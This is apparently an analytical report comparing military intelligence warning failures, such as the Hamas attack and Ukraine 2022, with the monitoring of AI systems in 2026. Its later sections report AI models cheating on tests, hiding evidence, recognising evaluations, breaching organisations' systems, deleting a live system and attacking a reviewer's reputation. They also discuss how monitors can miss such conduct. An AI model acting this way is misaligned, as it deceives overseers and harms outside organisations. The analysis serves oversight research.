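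The quiet border misled officers too. Hamas had organised violent riots there on Fridays throughout the summer, and investigators later concluded that demonstrations at the fence had covered the planting of explosives. A duty intelligence officer told the army's investigators that on 6 October he had nothing to write in his daily report. The sudden calm after months of disorder was a change in Hamas's behaviour, but officers found it reassuring. Unit 8200 could not have corrected them because its policy was not to follow Hamas's lower-ranking commanders, so hearing nothing from those commanders was not evidence that they were inactive.

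At 1 a.m. the Shin Bet reported emergency preparations but also signs of restraint, and judged that Hamas did not want escalation. At 3:03 it told the other security bodies that several Hamas brigades were activating phones and that, with other signs, this "could point to Hamas offensive activity". Halevi and the head of Southern Command spoke during the night and decided not to raise the alert for the 671 soldiers on duty with the Gaza Division over the holiday. They planned to increase aerial surveillance the next day. The Shin Bet sent a team south that could have dealt with a small infiltration. The attack began at 6:29, and 157 of the soldiers died that day.

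The officers also held back because they feared that Hamas would see the troops moving and realise that Israel had detected its preparations. Israel might then lose its sources. Zeira had kept his listening devices switched off in 1973 partly because of a similar fear. The army's investigators concluded that Israel could have prepared the troops better without exposing any source.

The investigators also found that nobody had held a structured assessment and that different officers saw different pieces of the evidence. They thought that a single authority with all the evidence would probably have issued an alert. This is plausible but hard to test, since the officers who knew most about Hamas were often the most certain that it would not attack.

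### What remains disputed

Nobody has yet produced a full account. PBS's *Israel's army admits failures on Oct. 7* reports that the army published only a summary of its findings. According to All Israel News's report on Turgeman's review, the army's first inquiries did not examine the Jericho Wall plan or its organisational culture. In a second-hand account based on a television report, Israel National News says Turgeman's team found that the head of Military Intelligence, Aharon Haliva, refused to hold a meeting about the SIM cards because he considered it unnecessary.

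The panel on Jericho Wall, led by retired general Roni Numa, had not finished its work by July 2026. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed, an Arabic-language newspaper, reported the panel's preliminary view that Israel had enough information and interpreted it wrongly. That is a fair account of how Israel handled the plan, but it fits the last night less well, because Israel had few human sources in Gaza and was not listening in on the lower-ranking commanders. On 4 October 2026 the army declared its investigations into the failures complete and gave V. a certificate of appreciation, according to JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026).

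None of these inquiries was asked to judge the government. The Shin Bet blamed a policy of buying calm, under which Israel let Qatar send millions of dollars to Gaza. Qatar denies that its aid went to Hamas. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's office blamed the head of the Shin Bet for not waking Netanyahu that night. In September 2026, the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth reported that Netanyahu had received warnings of a possible Hamas attack. The American magazine The Atlantic reported that Abbas Kamel, Egypt's former intelligence chief, had secretly visited Israel 11 days before the attack to deliver a warning. *Netanyahu blocking inquiry into Oct. 7 events, says former Israeli intelligence officer* (News, 2026) repeats both claims, which remain unconfirmed, and notes that Egypt has not commented.

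Israel set up the Agranat Commission within weeks of the end of the 1973 war, but three years after the Hamas attack it has no comparable commission. Ynet's *50 years and one day* reports that in July 2026 the government told the High Court not to order one before the coming election. The government has proposed an inquiry that would be set up differently, which the opposition rejects. Critics cited in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (Helm, 2026) say evidence is more likely to disappear the longer the country waits.

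### Ukraine in 2022

Twenty months earlier, American and British intelligence had warned correctly. Russia massed troops around Ukraine from the autumn of 2021, and the two governments said repeatedly and publicly that it might invade. Much of the evidence, including satellite pictures of the build-up, was public. France and Germany still doubted that Russia would invade. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began on 24 February 2022 and had to leave by road.

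Some signs pointed against an invasion. Russia had massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and then withdrawn many of them. It denied planning to attack, and in mid-February 2022 it announced that some units were returning to base. The force looked small for occupying a country of about forty million people. President Volodymyr Zelensky asked Western governments not to spread panic. A government seeking only concessions would also have threatened its neighbour with a large army, so much of the visible build-up was consistent with either a bluff or a war.

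French analysts doubted that Russia would invade Ukraine mainly because of the losses it would suffer. General Thierry Burkhard, who commanded France's armed forces, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that his services had thought conquering Ukraine would bring Russia monstrous losses and that it had other options. The CIA's estimators had reasoned in much the same way about Khrushchev in 1962, and the Israelis about Sadat in 1973. The French were right about the losses but wrong to assume that Putin saw them the same way, or that they would stop him.

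Paris and Berlin also distrusted American intelligence. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a study of how to judge warnings, traces their doubts to two American failures: the claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war and the surprise at how quickly Kabul fell to the Taliban in 2021. Iraq was a fair reason for caution, since American intelligence had overstated a threat there. But the Americans had expected the Afghan government to last longer than it did, so Kabul alone gave little reason to think they were exaggerating the danger to Ukraine.

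The Americans and British also made mistakes, about the war that followed. American officials feared that Kyiv might fall within days. In March 2022 General Scott Berrier, the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and that this had been a bad assessment. The French and American errors may have been connected. Someone who expects a quick Russian victory will find an invasion easier to believe in than someone who expects a long and costly war, as the French did, because it looks like a more sensible gamble for Moscow. American analysts apparently had good evidence of Russian plans as well, so they were not right by luck alone, but their forecast of an invasion may have been persuasive partly because of their mistaken view of how the war would go.

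The warning of Russia's invasion of Ukraine also failed to stop the war. Grønning and Stenslie, researchers at the Norwegian Intelligence School, still count it as a success. Writing for KCSI, a centre for intelligence studies at King's College London, they argue that the American and British governments believed the warning and had time to threaten Russia with consequences and help Ukraine prepare. They also insist that false alarms do harm, and give the Iraq war as their example. After the invasion of Ukraine, however, France's military intelligence chief lost his post for missing an attack.

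### Success in part

Ikani argues that calling a warning a "success" or "failure" doesn't show where it went wrong. She scores each warning in three areas. The analysis score depends on whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time, the process score on whether the warning reached people who could act on it, and the political score on whether leaders took it seriously and considered what to do. The possible grades in each area are complete failure, significant failure, mixed, near success and full success. She applies the scale to three cases.

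| Case | Analysis | Process | Political response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 in Britain | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Mixed |
| The European Union before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 | Mixed | Near success | Significant failure |

In the American case, intelligence agencies knew by 2015 that Russian hackers were inside the Democratic Party's network. An FBI agent telephoned the party's headquarters, and the operator transferred him to the general help desk. An employee who later spoke to him doubted that he was from the FBI. The party took nine months to cooperate fully. Before the annexation of Crimea, an EU consulate there reported Russian troop movements, and the Polish and Swedish foreign ministers warned their colleagues in person. Other officials dismissed the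 two as hawks. The ministers had already warned the right people, so a better reporting line would not have helped.

Ikani treats the American warning about Ukraine as a full success because Washington received it in time, believed it and considered its options. That is fair to the process and to the politicians, but "near success" would be a better grade because the analysts misjudged how the war would go. Leaders who expect an ally to collapse in days may prepare the wrong help. France and Germany received the same American warning, but their political response failed.

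She does not grade the Hamas attack, but her scale shows why the failures behind it are hard to fix with one reform. V.'s analysis was good, but the institution's analysis failed because it officially concluded that Hamas did not want a war. The process also failed, since the plan never reached Halevi. Nobody can yet grade the political response, because the inquiries have not established what Netanyahu knew.

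The grades are Ikani's judgements, made after the event, and another researcher might place the same case one step higher or lower. Even so, the scale can show where a fault lay more precisely than the word "failure" can. She also repeats an old paradox of warning, that a fully successful warning looks like a false alarm because leaders have used the time to prevent the threat. Such cases will mostly be missing from any list of successes.

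### How far organisation cures the problem

Israel had all the reforms in place in October 2023, but neither Military Intelligence nor the Shin Bet warned of the attack. Uri Bar-Joseph, a historian of the 1973 war, calls that war's legacy "largely ceremonial". He told Ynet that many people inside Military Intelligence had warned of the danger in 1973 and Zeira had ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. On his account, there was more disagreement before Israel had a system for encouraging it.

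The main reason is that the Shin Bet and Military Intelligence, though formally separate, both believed that Hamas was deterred and that a major attack would come from several fronts at once. The red teams agreed with most of this, so they added little independent judgment. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later* concludes that Israeli intelligence had a devil's advocate but no effective process for questioning its assumptions.

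V. used the right to dissent and wrote to senior officers, who overruled the warning because they did not believe it. This was not the failure the reformers had feared. A rule that protects junior analysts who disagree cannot make their superiors give the argument much weight. Nor should superiors accept every such argument, because somebody in a large organisation is usually predicting disaster, and officers who had acted on each prediction would have been wrong most of the time. V., however, had a captured plan and evidence of training to support the warning.

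One failure also cannot show that the reforms were useless. Nobody outside the agencies knows how many mistaken assessments the devil's advocate corrected between 1973 and 2023, and the corrected ones left no disaster for historians to study. According to INSS, the office's history proposes judging it by whether it makes analysts compete over interpretations, not by whether its own forecasts come true. That standard is reasonable for an office that has to argue against the most likely view, but it makes the office hard to test, because wrong forecasts never count against it.

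Competition among analysts may require enough people as well as permission to disagree. The former officer who wrote in JNS ran the branch that studied Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. He says that a stable network of analysts and collectors worked on Lebanon and challenged each other, while Israel depended on a small group for its understanding of Hamas. The comparison is suggestive at best, because he is praising his own branch and it did not face a surprise attack that day. But it is consistent with the failure to give the Gaza plan sustained attention.

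Some of the faults were ordinary and fixable. The army could have briefed each new chief of staff on the captured plan. It could have told officers in 2022 that the core of the plan was already four years old. Sources familiar with the discussions of Numa's panel think that Southern Command might then have asked for more troops and received them. In *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel?*, Roll blames the weak results of earlier reviews on agencies that resisted change and politicians who lacked the resolve to force it. Better organisation can get a warning to the person in charge, but that person may still find a harmless explanation for it.

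On 7 October, the army could have put 671 soldiers on alert for the morning while its analysts still disagreed about Sinwar. That would have been far less disruptive than calling up Israel's reserves in 1973.

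## Where do AI indicators disagree now, and how is that unlike watching an army?

Israeli officers disagreed in 2023 about what Hamas would do, but they knew who the enemy was and had a copy of its plan. People who monitor AI systems usually have no such enemy to study. Some look for signs that AI models are becoming able to do serious harm. Others look for loss of control, meaning an AI system operating outside human control. Their indicators conflicted repeatedly during 2026, partly because a model cheated on a test, a company reported on itself, models could recognise when they were being tested, and incidents became public months late.

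### A test result that depends on how cheating counts

METR, a nonprofit, tests AI models from several developers. One of its indicators is a model's time horizon, given here for a success rate of 50 percent. On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

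Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test, or using forbidden methods, instead of solving the task. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What this assumes |
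|---|---|---|---|
| As a failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have done the task honestly |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining attempts are typical |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Too long for the tasks to measure reliably | A forbidden shortcut is as good as a solution |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Under the usual rule, Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos, both from the rival company Anthropic. The highest figure suggests that Sol can do nearly seven weeks of full-time work, but the test tasks last a day at most, so they cannot show this. Leaving out the cheating left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper limit of that estimate was more than five years of full-time work.

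METR relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which together suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. This reading is reasonable, but some of the evidence came from OpenAI, Sol's developer, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

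The 11.3-hour figure from the usual rule also doesn't reflect that Sol can find hidden answers, a skill that would matter outside a test, or that it used this skill against its instructions. METR therefore had to report the cheating separately.

The number of trucks at a depot does not change because an analyst counts them, though armies also distort what analysts measure, as the Japanese navy did with false radio traffic in 1941. Sol's cheating, by contrast, was a response to the test itself, and METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Repeating the same test would have made each of the three figures more precise without showing which one to use.

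### A company that reports on itself

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reported that the company's model Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a model "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic based the figure on internal records such as Slack messages, and it did not find full autonomy in any area it measured. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

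Later that month Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with a system card, a developer's report on its safety tests. The card reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card estimated the pace at no less than 1.5 times the earlier one.

These two findings can both be true. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest, including the supervision and the experiments, took as long as before, the company would finish about 1.35 times as fast.

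Researchers disagree about how much AI assistance it would take to double the pace. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would require roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. The writer thinks a gain of about fivefold would be enough, and that another group's model implies about eightfold. If the observed gain was fourfold, Anthropic was far from doubling its pace by its own estimate but close to it by the writer's. In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code was as good and as concise as before, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, though others at METR disagree.

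Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the staff estimate from a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had made similar criticisms of a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, including that its sample was too small.

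Better evidence came in November. Anthropic had let METR examine internal data and interview staff from 12 August to 29 October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. As thezvi quotes it, Anthropic's index of benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. METR's best estimate replaced the September one within about six weeks.

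METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. If the pace had exactly doubled, that share would mean AI alone had made it about 1.8 times as fast. Whether AI has doubled the pace of Anthropic's research therefore depends on whether one counts the whole acceleration or only AI's share. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks the company has apparently already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

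In military warning, analysts collect evidence about an adversary who tries to hide it. Here the company being watched collects the evidence and controls what others see. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would make the risks worse. METR interpreted the evidence itself but relied on Anthropic to supply it, whereas in 1973 the Americans had some evidence of their own but relied on Israel to interpret it.

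*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews about detecting loss of control over AI with 14 experts, some of whom track hackers and war crimes through public information. The interviewees recommended treating AI companies as interested parties. One thought that dramatic accounts of exceptional abilities or of systems "going rogue" might serve commercial purposes.

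Anthropic has incentives both to overstate and to understate how much AI is speeding up its research. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a high figure for automation may attract investors, but a finding that it had crossed one of its own safety thresholds would be less welcome. Its public risk report in August said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The clearest sign of bias is METR's finding that this report "overall understates" the acceleration, as reported in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

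There is a more favourable reading. Anthropic invited METR in, and the system card for another model, Haiku 5.5, had already raised the estimate to 1.7. Some outsiders had expected a smaller speed-up than Anthropic reported; thezvi recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

METR's figure was higher than the Haiku card's because it included new models that Anthropic had not released, three of which had finished training between July and October. Someone who studied only the public models could argue that, apart from one jump with Mythos, the pace had not changed. A developer can use a new model privately for months, including for the research whose pace outsiders are trying to measure, whereas an army has to move new divisions to the border to use them, and satellites can photograph them there.

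### Clean results from models that recognise tests

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained two models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from the user. In tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in one model and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent in the other. But the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and models behaved better when they believed this. The researchers could not rule out that this recognition of being tested, called evaluation awareness, explained part of the improvement.

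Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model can recognise the test, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a monitor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model is dangerous. If a safe model would pass the test 95 percent of the time and a dangerous one 10 percent of the time, a pass lowers the probability of danger to about 3 percent. Now suppose that a dangerous model recognises the test 80 percent of the time and always behaves well when it does. It would pass 82 percent of the time, and a pass would lower the probability of danger only to about 18 percent. A clean result would then be a weak negative indication, much as Layton's failure to hear the carriers was in 1941.

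Most models may pass tests because they behave well. A model that recognises a test would not necessarily behave badly elsewhere, just as a driver who notices a police car may have been keeping to the speed limit anyway. To find out, a monitor needs to compare how the model behaves when it recognises a test and when it does not, which is hard.

AI monitors can sometimes read that a model intends to cheat, because many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Military analysts rarely had this advantage. But a chain of thought may not reveal everything that affects the model's behaviour, and the 2025 study found passages in odd, repetitive language that were difficult to interpret. If developers penalise suspicious reasoning in training, the model may also learn to leave it out, which is why METR praised OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought.

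In the same June post, METR described undesirable behaviour by Sol, including cheating and concealing what it had done. In one incident that OpenAI shared, Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported this behaviour, because it thought more dangerous tendencies would probably also come to light. It added that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

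This reasoning about a monitoring system is sound, but it can make a fear impossible to refute if visible faults are taken to show that the model is flawed and their absence to show that it is hiding them. Only evidence about how much the monitors miss can settle the question. Researchers can get some of this evidence by planting known misbehaviour and checking whether the monitors detect it. METR's *Featured Research* includes a March 2026 exercise that tested Anthropic's monitoring from an attacker's point of view.

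Anthropic's September figures have the same ambiguity. About 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer) were working on its main internal platform at any one time. According to Mint, an automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions the agents made in August. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reached human reviewers. The low rate could mean that the agents nearly always behaved well or that the monitors missed a lot of misbehavior. Without an estimate of how much the monitors miss, outsiders cannot tell which.

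### What was known before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 intruders broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that the intruders had probably been its own agents, according to OpenAI's August *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The agents had been taking a test of their hacking ability. METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

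METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an earlier warning, its Frontier Risk Report of May, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. But several incidents that had already happened were not yet public.

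| When it happened, 2026 | What happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during wrongly configured tests | 30 July |
| May | METR warned that a minimal rogue deployment was plausible | 19 May |
| June | An AI system gained access to an Australian government portal | After the July incident |
| June | METR reported Sol's cheating and concealment | 26 June |
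| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 16 July, without the attacker's identity |
| Summer | OpenAI's agents probed US government websites | September |

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported the earliest of these incidents, and the Associated Press reported the probing of US sites. People publicly discussing the risk in May and June could not take the April breaches into account. They had METR's general warning and some reports of models cheating, but no confirmed case of a leading company's agents breaking into another organisation.

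In June METR also read the faults in Sol in two ways, as evidence that the model misbehaved and as evidence that OpenAI could detect misbehaviour. The July attack weakened the second reading, because OpenAI identified its own agents nine days after the attack began and only after Hugging Face had disclosed it. But METR had said that OpenAI's practices were a good sign for catching catastrophic misalignment, meaning a model with dangerous aims of its own, not that OpenAI would prevent every incident.

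The July agents did not clearly have such aims. They were taking a hacking test, and METR's August investigation found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring worked. Sol's cheating in June included a similar attempt to uncover a task's hidden tests. In hindsight, the cheating looks like an early form of what happened in July. But it was a weak sign by itself, because models also cheat on tests without attacking anyone, and nobody has counted how often cheating leads to something worse.

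As before Pearl Harbor, different organisations held different pieces of evidence, and secrecy kept them from combining them. METR, for instance, had seen OpenAI's internal incidents under a confidentiality agreement. The attack's origin was much less like a military case. Warning analysts normally assume that a government has ordered the preparations they observe, but the July attack had no such order behind it, and the company running the agents learned of its own part from an investigation afterwards.

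### Where the comparison with an army fails

Bollinger and colleagues finished their paper on 23 June, less than three weeks before the attack. In a section called "Where Analogies Break", they examine whether methods for tracking human adversaries can detect loss of control. Their interviewees disagreed. One experienced investigator called the comparison "more restrictive than helpful". Even an unknown group of Russian-backed hackers has limited money and staff, and analysts can draw on decades of writing about Russia to infer what it might want. They would have no such background on an escaped AI agent. Another interviewee, who investigates human rights abuses, found the comparison useful as long as analysts state which assumptions they are keeping.

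The objection is strongest for an agent that has escaped its developer. Bollinger and colleagues think it is weaker for a case they consider more likely in the near term, in which an institution deploys a system that then goes beyond its task. Investigators would know what the system was told to do, what it had access to and who supervised it. Their example is a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025, chose to delete and rebuild the live system, and caused a 13-hour outage. Investigators can explain this without assuming hostile intent. But instructions do not always make behaviour predictable. Another agent, told to get its code accepted, responded to a rejection by trying to damage the reviewer's reputation.

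Grabo wanted analysts to begin by asking whether the adversary's leaders had committed themselves to war. An AI disaster may involve no equivalent decision, and so no date to predict. Loss of control might develop gradually as a system drifts from its purpose, or as its supervisors check its work less carefully and let it make decisions they never meant to hand over. In the second case, the important evidence may be how the supervisors behave. The military distinction between strategic and tactical warning also becomes hard to apply, because it depends on an attack that begins at a particular time.

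Developers do make decisions, however, such as training a larger model, giving agents access to the internet or releasing a product. These steps have dates and often leave traces, so military methods may suit monitoring AI companies better than monitoring models.

An unusual event is also harder to interpret when an AI system may have caused it. Analysts tracking hackers ask who was responsible, but Bollinger and colleagues say that analysts monitoring AI must first work out what kind of event they are seeing. A system may be pursuing the wrong goal, a person may have hijacked it, or it may be working normally in odd conditions. Sometimes people imitate AI, as may have happened on a social network advertised as a place for AI agents, where later analysis suggested that people ran or directed a significant share of the accounts.

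AI agents can also act faster than investigators work. One interviewee described an agent that was active on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break, which no person could manage. Such activity is strong evidence of a machine, though it does not show that the machine is out of control. This sign may become less useful, because an operator can tell an agent to work office hours and take lunch breaks.

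Analysts of the Soviet army could compare each exercise with many earlier ones. AI monitors have a short record, and developers replace models within months, so what was normal for one model may not be normal for the next. The interviewees generally favoured anomaly detection, which flags departures from defined normal behaviour. But the paper acknowledges that this method has a mixed record in cybersecurity, where human-written descriptions of known threats have often worked better. The choice of baseline also affects how to read METR's November assessment. Infobae reports that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow in 2023–2025, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

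Since no AI catastrophe has happened, analysts who want a likelihood ratio have to guess how often a sign would appear before one. Every warning of a catastrophe has so far looked like a false alarm, even if some were reasonable. Histories of surprise attack have the opposite bias, because they cover attacks that did happen, which makes the earlier warnings look correct.

In June, Bollinger and colleagues wrote that they could not check their methods against real cases of loss of control because nobody had confirmed any. The July attack gives them something to check against. They had rated unexpected external connections as a valuable sign that outsiders would struggle to detect without regulatory access to private data. This fits what happened, since Hugging Face noticed an intrusion and OpenAI traced it to its own agents. But one attack during a hacking test provides little evidence for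 calibrating their methods, and it was far from a catastrophe.

Missile-warning officers in 1979 and 1983 had never seen a nuclear attack either. But real missile tests had shown them what a launch looked like to a satellite or a radar, and a missile gives off the same heat in a test as in an attack. Those who monitor AI can also run tests, and can repeat them thousands of times at little risk, but a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

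## What should an AI monitor do when its indicators disagree?

The military cases suggest six steps for a monitor whose AI indicators conflict. Researchers have proposed some of these for AI, and the others are inferences from the warning record. Nobody appears to have tested all six together.

| Step | Source in warning practice | Status for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Log each anomaly with the harmless explanation offered for it | Grabo on signs dismissed one by one; the CIA's 1969 trial | Inference |
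| Write down what else that explanation predicts, and by when | Jervis on beliefs that no evidence could refute | Inference |
| Review the whole log and ask which entries share a cause | Israel's estimate of October 1973 | Proposed for AI incidents |
| Separate true negatives from tests that could not have detected anything | Grabo's negative indications | Partly in use |
| Give dissenters a route to decision-makers | Israel's reforms after 1973 | Partly proposed; the duty to reply is an inference |
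| Keep the assessment apart from the choice of response | Missile-warning officers; the President's board of 1990 | Partly proposed |

### What to write down

When a model cheats on a test or one score jumps, someone usually has a harmless explanation, and that explanation is usually right. The monitor should still record it beside the anomaly, with the date and the name of the person who offered it. Without a record of earlier explanations, sceptics can more easily dismiss signs one at a time. Incident databases are only a partial substitute for this record. According to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), the AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms as well as confirmed ones, but an anomaly that someone has explained away may never reach a database.

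Each entry in an AI log should name the model, the test software and the instructions used, details that a military log did not need. A developer may replace a model within months, and the software and instructions can change the result.

Volume is the obvious difficulty. Business Today reports that Anthropic's offline monitor flagged one or two transcripts in every 1,000. At that rate, about 100,000 flags a week implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read about 50. A monitor at that scale could log the kinds of behaviour that the automatic review dismisses and have people read a random sample of each kind to estimate how often the dismissals are wrong.

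Monitors should also record in the log what else would be true if the harmless explanation were right, and when they should be able to observe it. For example, if a monitor blames GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on the wording of METR's tasks, clearer wording should reduce the cheating. METR could check this within days by rerunning the tasks, whereas Israeli analysts could not ask Egypt to repeat its exercise. But AI monitors can lose the chance to check a prediction if the developer retires the model, so they should give each prediction a calendar date and make it cover the next model as well.

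People may choose predictions that are almost certain to come true. "The model will keep passing its safety tests" is a poor prediction, because a dangerous model that recognised the tests would pass them too. A useful prediction would probably fail if the alarming explanation were right, so someone who doubts the harmless explanation should help choose the prediction.

### How to read the log

In October 1973 the Israelis had an explanation for every warning sign, but the explanations were independent and unlikely all to be true, so they needed to be judged together. Gomez and colleagues propose a similar approach for AI. To decide whether an incident needs international attention, they would group incidents that share a technical, capability-related or contextual cause within a set period, then judge the severity of the group. They borrowed the idea from European Union rules that require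 financial firms to add up computer failures with the same root cause.

They tried the framework on ten cases. In one, thousands of users used the AI system Grok to make sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. A single image might rate 2 or 3 on the five-point severity scale, too low to trigger anything, but the images together were serious enough to escalate. The paper is not quite consistent, because it also reports that the case did not reach level 4 in any one category under the scale's written descriptions.

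The framework escalated five of the ten cases, issued a lower-level alert for two and discarded three. Like histories of surprise attack, the trial included only cases already notable enough for researchers to choose, so it provides little evidence about false alarms, which a grouping rule could increase.

Military warning signs with a common cause usually came from one government's plan, but AI incidents can share a cause that nobody intended. For example, Anthropic's models broke into other organisations from April 2026 during wrongly configured security tests, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July during a hacking test. Both may have happened because the companies tested hacking ability in environments that were not properly sealed. Neither company could have seen this common cause from its own log. Gomez and colleagues accept that some patterns will be visible only if developers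 share data.

A monitor who looks for a common cause can usually find one, as the KGB did with RYaN. The cause may be harmless, in which case several entries should count as roughly one, like the signs of a single military exercise. The monitor should therefore look for the single harmless cause that best explains the entries, as well as the single alarming one.

The monitor should also log reassuring results, each with an estimate of how likely the test was to detect the danger if it were present. AI tests can fail in ways that a satellite watching a depot does not. Saturated benchmarks, on which every recent model scores near the top, cannot measure further progress. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

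Research on AI and biological weapons has both problems. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models have saturated the questions about planning an attack and that no test deals specifically with delivering a weapon, so an honest entry for delivery would be "cannot tell". Anthropic ran trials of how much its models helped people write laboratory protocols. The gain was 1.82 times with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times with Opus 4.5, but Anthropic judged the later Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues warn that the samples were small and that Opus 4.6 may have underperformed because it recognised the trial.

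The recommendation to record a detection rate for every test is an inference from Grabo's advice. Evaluators already do part of this when they attack a monitoring system to see what it misses. Nobody can measure the rate for a catastrophe that has never happened, so if monitors insisted on an exact figure, they would have to report every reassuring result as "cannot tell". They can instead give a rough range based on planted cases, and note that real misbehaviour may be harder to catch.

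### Who hears the disagreement

Senior officers overruled V.'s warning before the Hamas attack, so permission to disagree is not enough. I infer from that failure that whoever receives a dissent should have to reply in writing and name the evidence that would change the decision. Dissenters should have to cite log entries so that the number of replies stays manageable.

In AI, the people with the best evidence usually work for the company whose conduct is in question. Gomez and colleagues argue for mandatory reporting because developers see most hazards first and have the least incentive to report them. Outside evaluators could also take an employee's objection to people who do not depend on the company for promotion. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them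 access comparable to its own employees'. But Anthropic grants the access and may also want to approve what the evaluators publish, as OpenAI did with METR's report on Sol.

Missile-warning officers could start bomber engines before they knew whether an attack was real, and the President's board wanted separate ratings for likelihood and harm. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes AI forecasts as one input among several. Two people who accept the same forecast may still choose differently because they have different aims, constraints and tolerance for risk.

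Separating the assessment from the choice of response matters more when the assessor would bear the burden of that response. If a finding obliges a company to delay a product, its staff have a reason to soften the finding. But decision-makers may ignore an assessment that comes without suggested actions. Sarma and colleagues think officials have underused forecasts partly because forecasts do not show what difference a decision would make. The assessor can avoid this by listing possible responses alongside the finding and letting someone else choose among them.

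### Anthropic's two figures, step by step

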